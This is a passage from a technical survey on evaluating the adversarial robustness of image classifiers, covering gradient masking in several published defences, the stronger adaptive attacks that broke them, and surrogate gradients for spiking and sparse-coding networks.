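A layer can leave an image nearly unchanged and still make the gradient misleading. The function f(x) = x + 0.002 sin(1000x) is smooth everywhere, and its output never differs from its input by more than about half a brightness level. But its slope is 1 + 2cos(1000x), which ranges from −1 to 3 and is negative for about a third of inputs. Backpropagation computes this slope correctly, yet an attacker who follows its sign moves the pixel the wrong way about a third of the time. A real front end can distort the gradient more, because each output pixel depends on many input pixels.

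The front end probably learned to mask gradients because it was trained to lower the loss on PGD's examples. A front end can do that by removing PGD's changes from the picture, or by distorting the gradient so that PGD no longer finds harmful changes. One that hardly alters the picture can't remove the changes, so it would have to distort the gradient. Boytsov and colleagues showed that the gradients were masked, but not that the masking arose in this way. Their recipe worked every time they tried it, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and with several architectures, including vision transformers.

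Checking the gradient for zeros would have exposed the problem with the ballot classifiers, but it does not help here. The team found no infinite or undefined values, and only 10–30% of the entries were smaller than 0.01, with or without the front end. The front end made the extreme values 10 to 100 times more extreme, but a tester with no reason for suspicion could easily overlook that.

On a single model, the gradient-free Square Attack exposes the gradient masking at once. It is less reliable against the ensemble, where a different model may answer each query, because a random change to the image can seem to help only because the model changed. An ensemble without front ends also resists Square Attack, but plain PGD breaks it because its three members share an architecture and the same adversarial examples fool all of them. AutoAttack as a whole fails only when the front ends disrupt its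 gradient attacks and the random choice of model disrupts Square Attack.

Boytsov and colleagues also tested whether AutoAttack fails on random ensembles in general. They adversarially trained ensembles of three different architectures, without the front ends. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the members' average accuracy under PGD, so it works on ensembles whose gradients are usable.

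The team got its most extreme result by adding front ends to adversarially trained classifiers. It tested these ensembles with AutoAttack's setting for random models and added Square Attack, because the released version of that setting runs only gradient attacks. The front end barely changes the image, so the team used a transfer attack as its adaptive attack. It ran APGD on the classifier alone and then submitted the resulting images to the complete ensemble.

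| Budget in the classifiers' training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 90.8 ± 2.5% | 18.2 ± 3.6% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 89.0 ± 2.8% | 35.6 ± 4.3% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 80.2 ± 3.5% | 45.2 ± 4.4% |

The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the time had a robust accuracy of 71.1%, so AutoAttack's figure of 90.8% would have been a record by almost 20 points. AutoAttack also ranked the three ensembles in the opposite order to the transfer attack, so someone who relied on it would have chosen the one that did worst under that attack.

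The intervals are wide because the team tested only 500 pictures, to save computing time. If a share p of n randomly chosen pictures survives, the uncertainty is about

± z √(p(1 − p)/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval and 2.58 for a 99% interval. With p = 0.908 and n = 500, this gives ±2.5 points at 95% and ±3.3 at 99%. The team labels its intervals as 99%, but their widths fit 95%. Testing all 10,000 pictures would have made them about 4.5 times narrower. Neither point matters much when the two attacks differ by 73 percentage points.

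### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training. It combines three ideas.

The first defence shrinks each 32-by-32 picture to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges these versions to full size and stacks them with the original, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of 3. It also adds random noise, shifts each version by up to three pixels, and slightly changes the contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan modelled this on the small, constant movements of the human eye.

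The second idea is to use predictions from inside the network, made by a separate linear classifier trained on the output of each layer of a ResNet-152. When the final prediction was attacked, the classifiers on earlier layers mostly still recognised the right class, and when a middle layer was attacked, mainly the middle layers failed. An attacker would therefore have to fool many layers at once. But these experiments attacked only one layer at a time, so they do not rule out a small change that fools most layers together.

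The third idea, CrossMax, is a way of combining the layers' predictions so that one badly fooled layer cannot decide the result. Suppose three layers give these logits for a picture of a cat, and an attacker has fooled the third:

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 1 | 14 |

Averaging gives 3.7 for cat, 2.3 for dog and 5 for car, so the attack succeeds. CrossMax works as follows:

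1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all of its logits. The rows become (0, −2, −5), (0, −1, −3) and (−12, −13, 0).
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any layer now gives it. Only dog changes, to −1, 0 and −12.
3. Take the median for each class, which gives 0 for cat, −1 for dog and −3 for car.

Cat wins, but the example also shows why CrossMax hinders gradient attacks. The first two layers rank cat first, so its score in each is a logit minus itself. That score stays at exactly zero when the picture changes slightly, so its gradient is zero. The score for car depends only on the second layer, so its gradient contains no information about the other two. When the defence combines the layers of one network, it uses the third-highest value instead of the median, so the correct class keeps a score of zero as long as at least three layers rank it first.

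Under AutoAttack's setting for random models, one such network had 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 46% on CIFAR-100. Combining three networks raised these to 72% and 48%, and adding light adversarial training raised them to 78% and 51%. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench at the time had 42.67%. The 72% was measured on only 128 images, so its 95% interval is about ±8 points.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also argued that the gradients were sound. When they started from a blank image and let an attack change it without limit, recognisable features of the target class appeared. Many robust networks have this property, and an attack with useless gradients would be unlikely to produce such features.

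### Building the attack in stages

Two groups retested the defence and merged their results in *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024; revised February 2025). To find out what was stopping existing attacks, they first plotted the loss for pictures near a test image, along one direction that led to an adversarial example and another chosen at random. The surface was full of tall spikes. Holding the defence's random choices fixed made it much smoother but left a dip that could trap an attack. Averaging over many random choices also removed most of the spikes. The original attack passed only 60% of the time in another check, which uses adversarial examples that the tester plants in advance.

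The team then changed the attack step by step. The designers had not released the larger models behind the 72% figure, so the team trained its own models with the designers' code. The table gives the accuracy on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + averaging in place of CrossMax during the search | 32.6% | 22.2% |
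| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more EOT runs, margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a separate APGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD already beat AutoAttack by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. The team attributes this to the number of steps. Each step involves new random choices, so a long run partly averages them out.

Next, the team replaced CrossMax with a simple average of the layers' logits, generated adversarial examples against that network and tested them on the real defence. This lowered accuracy by another 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. The examples worked better than those from a direct attack, so CrossMax had been masking the gradient rather than making the network robust. Athalye and colleagues had found that a stand-in should replace a layer only on the backward pass, but here it worked on both passes, presumably because a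 change to the image that fools most layers defeats either way of combining them.

EOT lowered accuracy by 5 and 3 points. The next stage lowered it by another 16 and 6 points but made three changes at once: up to 400 PGD steps, up to 100 averaged gradients per step, and the margin loss instead of cross-entropy. The report does not separate their effects. The size of each drop also depends on the order of the stages. EOT might have lowered accuracy more if it had come first, and part of the drop in the last stage comes from extra averaging. But AutoAttack's setting for random models already averages 20 gradients per step, so that much averaging was clearly not enough while CrossMax was in place.

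The second group attacked the network without CrossMax, using APGD with 100 averaged gradients per step. This left 16.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 16.8% on CIFAR-100. Starting the search with three times the budget, then reducing it to twice the budget and finally the real one, lowered accuracy by about a point, and increasing the steps to 1,000 brought it to 13.8% and 15.9%. In the last row of the table, a picture counts as robust only if it survived both groups' attacks. With 100 pictures, the 95% interval around 11% is about ±6 points, so the small differences between the last stages mean little, but the fall from 62% to 11% is far outside that range.

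### An error in the first retest

In the first version of their report, in November 2024, four of the authors had claimed that accuracy fell almost to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced this to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round was supposed to stay within 8/255 of the original picture, but it measured its changes from the previous round's output instead. Fort recorded maximum changes of 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three, and 20 rounds could reach 160/255. The authors confirmed and corrected the mistake.

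Attack results therefore need checking too. For the revised version, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial examples to disk and wrote a separate program to test them on the original defence and data. Such a program can catch any image that exceeds the budget, however complicated the search was.

Fort ran his own attack within the proper limit, against a stronger model that uses all 54 layers. He reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100, compared with 13.6% in the revised retest. Both figures are far below 48%, and they do not conflict because the models and attacks differ.

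He also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure of the model. His attack made the model label a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. When he showed the two altered pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of possible answers, most people agreed with the model. If a change of 8/255 really makes one object look like another, the new label is arguably correct. But two pictures and a short list of answers are weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes resembled the new class. The best models on RobustBench also classify more than 70% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at this budget, so ambiguous pictures could account for only a small part of the fall to 11%.

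The retest also undercuts the argument that recognisable features in the gradients are evidence of robustness, because this defence has gradients that people can interpret but little robustness. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier defence, ME-Net, had the same combination.

### Dummy classes

The third defence is meant to address the main drawback of adversarial training, which is that it lowers accuracy on clean images. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, attacked networks trained with four versions of adversarial training and found that the networks mostly failed on the same pictures. They concluded that requiring the same label for a picture and its adversarial version is too strict. Their method, DUCAT, adds a dummy class for each real class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10.

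In the last stage of adversarial training, DUCAT sets the target for a clean picture of a cat to 75% cat and 25% dummy cat, and the target for an adversarial one to 100% dummy cat. When the network is in use, a final rule changes dummy cat to cat, so both outputs count as correct. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, DUCAT raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%.

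In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed why the second figure was too high. With DUCAT, the easiest wrong output for an attack to reach is the correct class's dummy partner, which the final rule turns back into the right answer.

Following the gradient of the cross-entropy loss leads an attack directly to dummy cat, because it raises each wrong logit in proportion to its probability. If the network gives 70% to cat, 25% to dummy cat and 5% to everything else, dummy cat gets five sixths of the upward push. The margin loss is even worse for the attacker, because it raises only the largest wrong logit, which here is dummy cat. This probably explains why an attack with the margin loss left 73.03% accuracy, while PGD with cross-entropy left 62.71%. Once dummy cat has the largest logit, AutoAttack records a success and stops working on the image.

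A real success requires some other class to beat both partners. If y′ is the dummy partner of y, the condition is

max(z(y), z(y′)) < max z(k), taken over all k other than y and y′.

DAWA pursues this goal with a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses,

α · [−log p(y)] + (1 − α) · [−log p(y′)], where α = 1/(1 + exp(−c(z(y) − z(y′)))).

When cat is far ahead of dummy cat, α is close to 1 and the attack mainly lowers cat's logit. As dummy cat catches up, the weight shifts to lowering dummy cat's. Suppose both are at 45%, with 10% left for the other classes. Ordinary cross-entropy would push cat's logit down with a strength of 0.55 and dummy cat's up with 0.45. With DAWA's loss, α is 0.5, so both logits go down with a strength of 0.05 each and those of the other classes go up with a combined 0.10. The constant c sets how quickly the weight shifts. A value of about 2 worked best on the PGD-trained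 network, and an abrupt switch worked less well. DAWA also rescales the logits, using the earlier version of the method that Yu, Xu and colleagues analysed.

The table compares networks with and without dummy classes. MART and Cons-AT are later variants of adversarial training. The last column uses the longer version of DAWA, which runs for 1,000 steps and also targets particular classes.

| Training | Without dummy classes, AutoAttack | With dummy classes, AutoAttack | With dummy classes, DAWA |
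|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Cons-AT, CIFAR-10 | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| PGD, CIFAR-100 | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| MART, CIFAR-100 | 25.00% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| Cons-AT, CIFAR-100 | 25.39% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

In all six cases the dummy classes seem to have made the network less robust, by 7 to 17 points, which appears to be the usual tradeoff for higher clean accuracy. A stronger attack might lower the first column a little, but AutoAttack is usually accurate on plain adversarially trained networks. A chart in the DAWA paper gives 56.80% and 26.42% for the first network, where the table has 58.61% and 29.52%, but the conclusion is the same with either pair.

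The new goal mattered far more than computing time. A 100-step version of DAWA lowered the first network's accuracy to 32.01%, and after three steps accuracy was already lower than under AutoAttack. A tester could also give AutoAttack the right goal by merging each class with its dummy partner before the attack, using the larger of the two logits, and running AutoAttack on the resulting ten outputs.

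DAWA uses the list of which dummy belongs to which class. Wang and colleagues could object to this, because their threat model gives the attacker the network and its weights but not the list, and they point out that a designer could arrange the outputs in any order. But a fixed list is hard to keep secret, and they concede that an attacker could work it out from queries. An attacker with the weights should need only a few clean pictures, because training gives a clean picture's dummy class a target of 25%, which will usually make it the second-highest output.

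### What the original results already showed

The three causes need different checks. The front end and CrossMax give an attack poor gradients, so it helps to search for adversarial examples on a network without those components. With a dummy class, the gradients are useful but lead the attack to a harmless output. BPDA, EOT and extra steps don't fix this, and neither does Square Attack, because it counts the same false successes.

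Boytsov and colleagues diagnosed the front end's gradient masking from clear evidence. Accuracy fell slowly as the attack budget grew and was still above zero when the attacker could replace the whole picture. They also ran a version of PGD that estimates the gradient by making small changes to pixels. On an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18, it was weaker than normal PGD, leaving 53% accuracy against 42%. On the ResNet-18 with a front end in the first table, it left 5% where normal PGD left 88%. Much of this evidence was hidden in the ensembles. Square Attack lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 41.0% on a single adversarially trained model with a front end, but only from 92.4% to 90.8% on the matching ensemble, a difference of eight pictures out of 500. A tester who looked only at the ensemble could have missed that sign, but could still have used the frozen classifiers for a transfer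 attack.

In Ensemble everything everywhere, Fort and Lakshminarayanan list 44.53% accuracy after the last attack for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, but a final accuracy of 64.06%. The final figure most likely comes from running the altered images through the network again with new random choices. That is a fair way to score a randomized network, but the gap of about 20 points suggests that many adversarial examples worked only for the random choices used during the attack, and that the attack needed to average over more of them.

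They could also have tested CrossMax with networks they already had. In one experiment they combined the same ten ordinary networks in several ways and attacked each combination at 4/255. Accuracy was 4% without CrossMax's two subtractions, 22% with both, and 0% with both in reverse order. They took this as support for their chosen order. Testing the 22% version on adversarial examples made against the 4% version would have helped to show whether the gain was real.

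Wang and colleagues came closest to finding the flaw in their own defence. They tested whether an attacker could get around the dummy classes by aiming at a different class, using ten-step PGD towards a random one. The attack lowered the accuracy of their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network by 9.9 points, to 73.02%, without dummy classes, and by 18.6 points, to 70.23%, with them. Under untargeted PGD, the dummy classes had seemed to add 13 points. Wang and colleagues concluded that the targeted attack was no threat because it left accuracy higher than the untargeted one did. But a random target is often hard to reach, and they did not try each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

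## Spiking neural networks: when the attacker must choose the gradient

A spiking neural network is discontinuous throughout, like the k-WTA network, but engineers designed it that way to save energy, not to stop attacks. Its neurons send each other only ones and zeros, so specialised chips can replace most multiplications with additions. Because each neuron's output jumps between these two values, backpropagation has no usable derivative. Anyone who trains or attacks the network must choose a substitute, and the network's measured robustness depends heavily on which one the attacker chooses.

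### How a spiking neuron works

The network processes a picture over several time steps, often four or eight. With the usual input scheme, direct encoding, it receives the same pixel values at every step. Each neuron keeps a running total called the membrane potential, V, which gradually leaks away. The most common model, the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron, updates it as follows:

V(t + 1) = λV(t) + (1 − λ)I(t + 1).

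Here I is the weighted sum of the inputs from the previous layer, and λ is the share of the old potential that remains. If V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a 1, called a spike, and V resets to zero before the next update. Otherwise it sends a 0.

Suppose λ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and the input stays at 1.6. The potential is 0.8 after the first step and 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 after the second, so the neuron fires and resets to zero. Over four steps, its output is 0, 1, 0, 1. Any constant input from 1.34 to 1.99 produces the same output, so the derivative is zero throughout that range. At 1.33 the output changes to 0, 0, 1, 0, and at 2 the neuron fires at every step.

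A surrogate gradient replaces the derivative of this jump with a smooth bump centred on the threshold. It is a form of BPDA, applied to every neuron at every time step. One popular bump is the derivative of an arctangent curve,

g(u) = α / (2[1 + (παu/2)²]),

where u is the potential minus the threshold and α is the sharpness. The area under the bump is always 1, so a larger α makes it taller and narrower.

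The surrogate influences the weights during training, but the finished network doesn't contain it. Two attackers with the same weights can therefore compute different gradients. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) tested several surrogates on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a rectangular one. FGSM at a budget of 8/255 had a success rate of 52.36% with the training surrogate, 27.20% with a rectangle half as wide, and 68.56% with an arctangent. The paper's own surrogate, PDSG, which adapts its width to the spread of the membrane potentials, reached 79.56%.

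### Sharp and flat surrogates

The true derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so a sharp surrogate is closer to it than a flat one. With α = 20, the arctangent surrogate is 10 at the threshold and 0.04 at a distance of 0.5. With α = 2, the two values are 1 and 0.29.

A sharp surrogate gives most of the weight to neurons near their thresholds, the ones a small change to the picture can flip. But backpropagation multiplies the surrogate's values across many layers and time steps, so most of the gradient vanishes before it reaches the picture. A flat surrogate preserves more of the gradient but also gives weight to neurons that no change within the budget could flip, so the gradient may point the wrong way.

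Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, a different team from the one that proposed dummy classes, let the sharpness vary from neuron to neuron. They measure vanishing by G(u), the area under the bump between −|u| and |u|. For the arctangent this is

G(u) = (2/π) arctan(πα|u|/2),

which is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 far away from it. For the true derivative, G is 1 at any distance from the threshold.

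Their method, the adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG), makes each surrogate as sharp as it can while keeping the average of G below a limit A. The curve of G flattens as the distance grows, so the average of G is never more than G at the average distance. It is therefore enough to set G at the average distance equal to A, which gives

α = ω / (average of |u|), with ω = (2/π) tan(πA/2).

With A = 0.87, ω is about 3.07. A neuron whose potential is typically 0.1 from the threshold gets α = 31, and one that is typically 1 away gets α = 3.1. At those distances the surrogate gradients are 0.63 and 0.063, so the neuron that is ten times closer to the threshold has a surrogate gradient ten times as large.

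The attack keeps a separate average for every neuron, time step and image, and updates it at each iteration. It also adds to the denominator a multiple of the typical deviation from that average, which makes the surrogate slightly flatter.

Wang and colleagues also modified PGD, which moves every pixel by a full step even if the pixel's gradient keeps changing sign. Their attack, SA-PGD, divides a decaying sum of recent gradients by the square root of a decaying sum of their squares. If the sign keeps changing, the gradients mostly cancel in the first sum while their squares still add up in the second, so the pixel hardly moves. SA-PGD also caps each pixel's move at the current step size, which follows APGD's schedule. A similar attack without the cap beat APGD in short runs but fell behind in longer ones.

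### What the success rate counts

Wang and colleagues tested networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR10-DVS, a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with a camera that registers changes in brightness. They used four kinds of adversarial training, all against five-step PGD at a budget of 8/255:

- Standard adversarial training has no additional penalty.
- RAT adds a penalty on the weights to limit how much each layer can amplify a change.
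- Sparse-gradient training adds a penalty that pushes most of the gradient towards zero.
- TRADES rewards accuracy on clean pictures and similar predictions for clean and altered ones.

On the CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, the baseline attack, APGD with the surrogate gradient used in training, had a success rate of 75.38% after 100 steps. ASSG with SA-PGD reached 88.44%. HART, the best of the earlier methods, combines information about firing rates and spike timing, and reached 79.49% with SA-PGD.

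The paper does not say whether the success rate is the share of all test inputs that the network gets wrong under attack, or the share of only those it got right before. The CIFAR10-DVS results suggest the first. All the clean accuracies and all 48 success rates there are multiples of 0.1%, as they would be if each were calculated from 1,000 test recordings. For a network with a clean accuracy of 79.70%, a success rate calculated from only the 797 correctly classified recordings would be a multiple of 0.1% about one time in ten. Unless the team rounded only the CIFAR10-DVS figures in the table, it counted every test input.

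If the attack success rate counts all pictures, robust accuracy is 100% minus that rate, so it fell from 24.62% to 11.56%. If the rate counts only pictures that were originally classified correctly, that result must be multiplied by the clean accuracy of 78.69%, so robust accuracy fell from 19.4% to 9.1%. The table uses the first definition. Under the second, its figures under attack would be about a fifth lower.

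| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Training surrogate, APGD | ASSG, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIF neurons, standard adversarial training | 78.69% | 24.62% | 11.56% |
| LIF neurons, RAT | 80.03% | 29.19% | 13.56% |
| LIF neurons, sparse gradients | 77.93% | 39.18% | 23.00% |
| LIF neurons, TRADES | 81.06% | 33.73% | 20.44% |
| Parallel neurons, standard adversarial training | 77.37% | 21.51% | 1.44% |

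*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* must use the other definition, because it reports a success rate of 4.10% on a network that already misclassifies 9.35% of clean pictures. The two papers' success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

The parallel neurons in the last row of the table have no reset. They compute their potentials for all time steps at once, as learned combinations of the inputs from every step. With the training surrogate, the attack had a success rate of 78.49%, so this network seemed almost as robust as the first one in the table. ASSG with SA-PGD raised the rate to 98.56%. HART's success rate was below 45%, probably because its formula assumes a particular type of neuron.

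Much of the improvement on LIF neurons does not require a separate sharpness for each neuron. With SA-PGD throughout, the attack success rate on the first network was 75.11% with the training surrogate, 84.04% with the best single-sharpness arctangent and 88.44% with ASSG. A tester who tried arctangents of different sharpness would have got about two thirds of the gain.

Wang and colleagues report in their supplement that a larger deviation term raised the 88.44% to 89.30%, and they leave the explanation for future work. ASSG is also practical to run. A 100-step attack on 256 pictures took 15.4 seconds, compared with 11.3 seconds with the training surrogate.

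### Ten steps, a hundred and a thousand

Two earlier methods, PDSG and RGA, had looked better than the training surrogate. RGA, from *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023), bases the gradient on how often neurons fire. In the PDSG paper, PGD attacks on an adversarially trained network succeeded 28.23% of the time with the training surrogate, 46.50% with RGA and 62.16% with PDSG.

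When Wang and colleagues ran APGD for 100 steps, the order reversed. On their CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, the attack's success rate was 75.38% with the training surrogate, 69.31% with PDSG and 63.94% with RGA. The training surrogate also beat both methods on the other 11 combinations of dataset and training method in the main comparison.

Wang and colleagues point out that the earlier papers compared the methods with only ten steps of PGD, which may favour methods that raise the loss quickly at first. The networks also differed between papers, so the number of steps may not be the only reason the results differ. But in the loss curves for a single network, the training surrogate and HART started ahead of ASSG and ended behind it, so the order of the methods can change during a run.

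With ASSG, the success rate was still rising slightly after 1,000 steps for every version of PGD the team used, and the loss only began to level off at about that point. The 11.56% after 100 steps is therefore an upper bound that a longer attack would lower. With the other surrogates, the loss levelled off much earlier and at a lower value.

### Random input spikes

Although ASSG did better in other tests, HART slightly outperformed it on networks with a Poisson encoder. This encoder turns each pixel into random spikes, with brighter pixels more likely to produce a spike at each time step. Wang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that used this encoder, using EOT with ten samples per step. After 50 steps of SA-PGD, HART had a success rate of 63.60% and ASSG 62.84%. HART was also slightly ahead on CIFAR-100 and when the team used APGD.

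The difference on CIFAR-10 is small enough to be chance. The accuracy left after the attack matters more. If the rate counts all inputs, HART left 36.40%, over three times as much as ASSG left on the same type of network with direct encoding. Some of that may be real robustness, since random noise in the input can make a classifier more stable. But the attack ran for half as many steps as the others and averaged only ten gradients per step. Finding out how much of the 36.40% is real robustness would take a longer attack with more averaging.

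### Keeping the worst of several results

Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, had already criticised earlier tests for ignoring the attacker's choice of surrogate gradient. They proposed running the same attack with many surrogates and counting an image as robust only if all of these attacks fail.

*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Schmolli, Baronig et al., 2025) reports the result for each of 19 ways of approximating the gradient. The table gives some of these results for FGSM at 8/255. The network was adversarially trained with 90% of its connections removed, and its clean accuracy is 87.4%.

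| How the attack approximated the gradient | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Identity function | 85.78% |
| Narrowest rectangle | 85.47% |
| ReLU in place of each spiking neuron | 80.73% |
| Average firing rates | 42.80% |
| Training surrogate | 38.79% |
| Best single surrogate, an exponential curve | 34.29% |
| All 19, worst result for each picture | 27.8% |

The identity function works well as a stand-in for layers that clean up a picture, but here it was almost useless. The combined result for all the surrogates is 6.5 points below the result for the best single surrogate, so different surrogates work on different pictures.

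The combined attack tries many surrogates but gives every neuron the same one in each run, whereas ASSG adapts the surrogate to each neuron but uses only one value of A for all pictures. Wang and colleagues did not compare ASSG with a combined attack, so it is unclear which is stronger. A tester could add ASSG to the collection.

Schmolli and colleagues also tested the combined PGD attack with more steps. On a network with 30% of its connections removed, accuracy fell from 27.9% with 10 steps to 25.4% with 40. They took the small drop as a sign that the gradients were reliable. The later results with ASSG make that less convincing, because an attack with a fixed surrogate can level off even when a better surrogate would lower accuracy further.

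### Networks trained by local rules

Some researchers train spiking networks without ordinary backpropagation, which is resource-intensive on specialised chips and unlike what happens in a brain. Backpropagation sends the error back through the same weights the network uses in the forward pass. One alternative, feedback alignment, replaces those weights with fixed random ones in the backward pass. Another sends the output error directly to each layer through random weights, and a third gives each layer its own loss.

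These rules can train a network, but the backward signal is not the gradient of the network's loss. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (Lin and Sengupta, 2025) replaced the backward weights of a small network with random ones, layer by layer, and FGSM became weaker with each replacement. An attacker who relies on the training rule's own signal will therefore overestimate the network's robustness.

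Lin and Sengupta copy the trained weights into an identical network that uses ordinary backpropagation with surrogate gradients, and attack the copy. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of hand gestures, this attack was stronger than those using the local signals. They conclude that the apparent robustness was "largely an artifact of gradient obfuscation".

They describe the method as a transfer attack, but when the attacker has the real weights, it is a white-box attack with a better backward pass, because the copy gives the same output as the target for every image. They also regard the random feedback as a new kind of gradient obfuscation, although it fits Athalye and colleagues' description of a shattered gradient, which includes incorrect gradients.

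The tests may still overstate these networks' robustness. PGD ran for only three steps of 0.07, which can move a pixel by at most 0.21, but the largest MNIST budget was 96/255, or about 0.38.

### Are spiking networks inherently robust?

Özdenizci and Legenstein trace the idea of inherent robustness to early studies, which found that spiking networks resisted black-box attacks better than ordinary networks. Some also found that direct training and random input spikes made spiking networks more robust. A common explanation is that small changes can disappear when a neuron turns its potential into a one or a zero, as in the example above. But when the potential is just below the threshold, a tiny increase is enough to make the neuron spike.

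Without adversarial training, spiking networks have almost no robustness at the usual budget. On the CIFAR-10 network in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, FGSM with the training surrogate succeeded 52.36% of the time, but PGD succeeded 99.81% of the time with the same surrogate and 100% with PDSG.

Schmolli and colleagues trained an ordinary network adversarially, copied its weights into a spiking network, trained that adversarially too, and compared the two. The first three rows of the table give accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy. The attack on the spiking network used all the surrogates.

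| Attack | Ordinary network | Spiking network |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, 2/255 | 79.5% | 62.6% |
| APGD, 4/255 | 57.9% | 47.9% |
| APGD, 8/255 | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Square Attack, 8/255, 500 queries | 61.1% | 52.3% |
| Square Attack, 8/255, 5,000 queries | 32.7% | 36.3% |

The spiking network was slightly ahead only at the largest budget, 8/255, and under Square Attack it was ahead only after many queries. At 2/255, the budget used in training, it was 17 points behind. Schmolli and colleagues consider Square Attack the fairer comparison because it needs no surrogate gradient. But Square Attack left the spiking network 15 points more accurate than APGD did, so it missed many adversarial examples. The extra training could also account for the small advantage at 8/255.

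Lin and Sengupta still credit spiking networks with some inherent robustness, because FGSM on copied weights did less damage to them than to ordinary networks. FGSM with a single surrogate is too weak to support that conclusion.

The adversarially trained spiking networks that Wang and colleagues attacked do not look inherently robust either. With direct encoding, the best LIF network in their main CIFAR-10 comparison kept 23.00% accuracy, while the ordinary network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The networks differ in size and training, so the neurons may not be the main cause of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training is too weak, because it takes only a few steps and uses an inaccurate surrogate. Weak training attacks had already limited the robustness of thermometer encoding and k-WTA. Training spiking networks against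 a stronger attack might therefore make them more robust.

*Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) describes sparse-gradient training as a way to suppress the gradients that attackers use. That description could equally apply to gradient masking, but the training kept most of its benefit under the stronger attack. Its lead over standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 fell from 14.6 points to 11.4.

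*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that neurons close to their firing thresholds limit robustness. Moving these neurons further from their thresholds should make them harder to flip, but it would also shrink the gradient an attacker gets from any fixed surrogate. Such a defence therefore needs testing with surrogates that adapt to the new distances.

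## Sparse-coding layers: from images to spoken commands

A sparse-coding layer also borrows from neuroscience. Its neurons have membrane potentials and thresholds like those of spiking neurons, but its outputs are numbers that change continuously with the input. The layer has no simple formula for its output and instead solves a small optimisation problem iteratively for each input. This makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to decide how to get a gradient through the iterations.

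### Describing an input with few features

The layer stores a dictionary Φ of features, which are small patterns such as edges at different angles. It describes an input s by a code a, a list with one number per feature. The code is the one that minimises

½‖s − Φa‖² + λ Σ |aₖ|.

The first term measures how far the input is from its reconstruction Φa, the sum of the features weighted by their code numbers. The second term penalizes every nonzero code number, so most features stay unused. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a less accurate reconstruction.

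Many sparse-coding layers solve this problem with the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), in which neurons with similar features suppress each other. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, give its update rule. Neuron k has a potential uₖ that changes at the rate

(1/τ)(bₖ − Σ Gₖₙaₙ − uₖ), summed over all other neurons n.

Here bₖ measures how well the input matches feature k, Gₖₙ is the overlap between features k and n, and τ sets the speed. The neuron's output aₖ is uₖ − λ if uₖ is above λ, and zero otherwise.

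Suppose a layer has two features of length 1 with an overlap of 0.8, λ is 0.2, and the input is exactly the first feature. The matches are b = (1, 0.8). An ordinary layer with the same threshold would output 0.8 and 0.6. In the LCA layer, both potentials start at zero and move halfway towards their current targets at each step. After one step the outputs are 0.3 and 0.2. The first neuron then gradually suppresses the second, whose output reaches zero at step 15, and the code settles at (0.8, 0).

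An inactive neuron passes no gradient back to the input unless a small change would activate it. This resembles k-WTA, but the LCA code doesn't jump when a neuron becomes active, because the neuron's output starts from zero.

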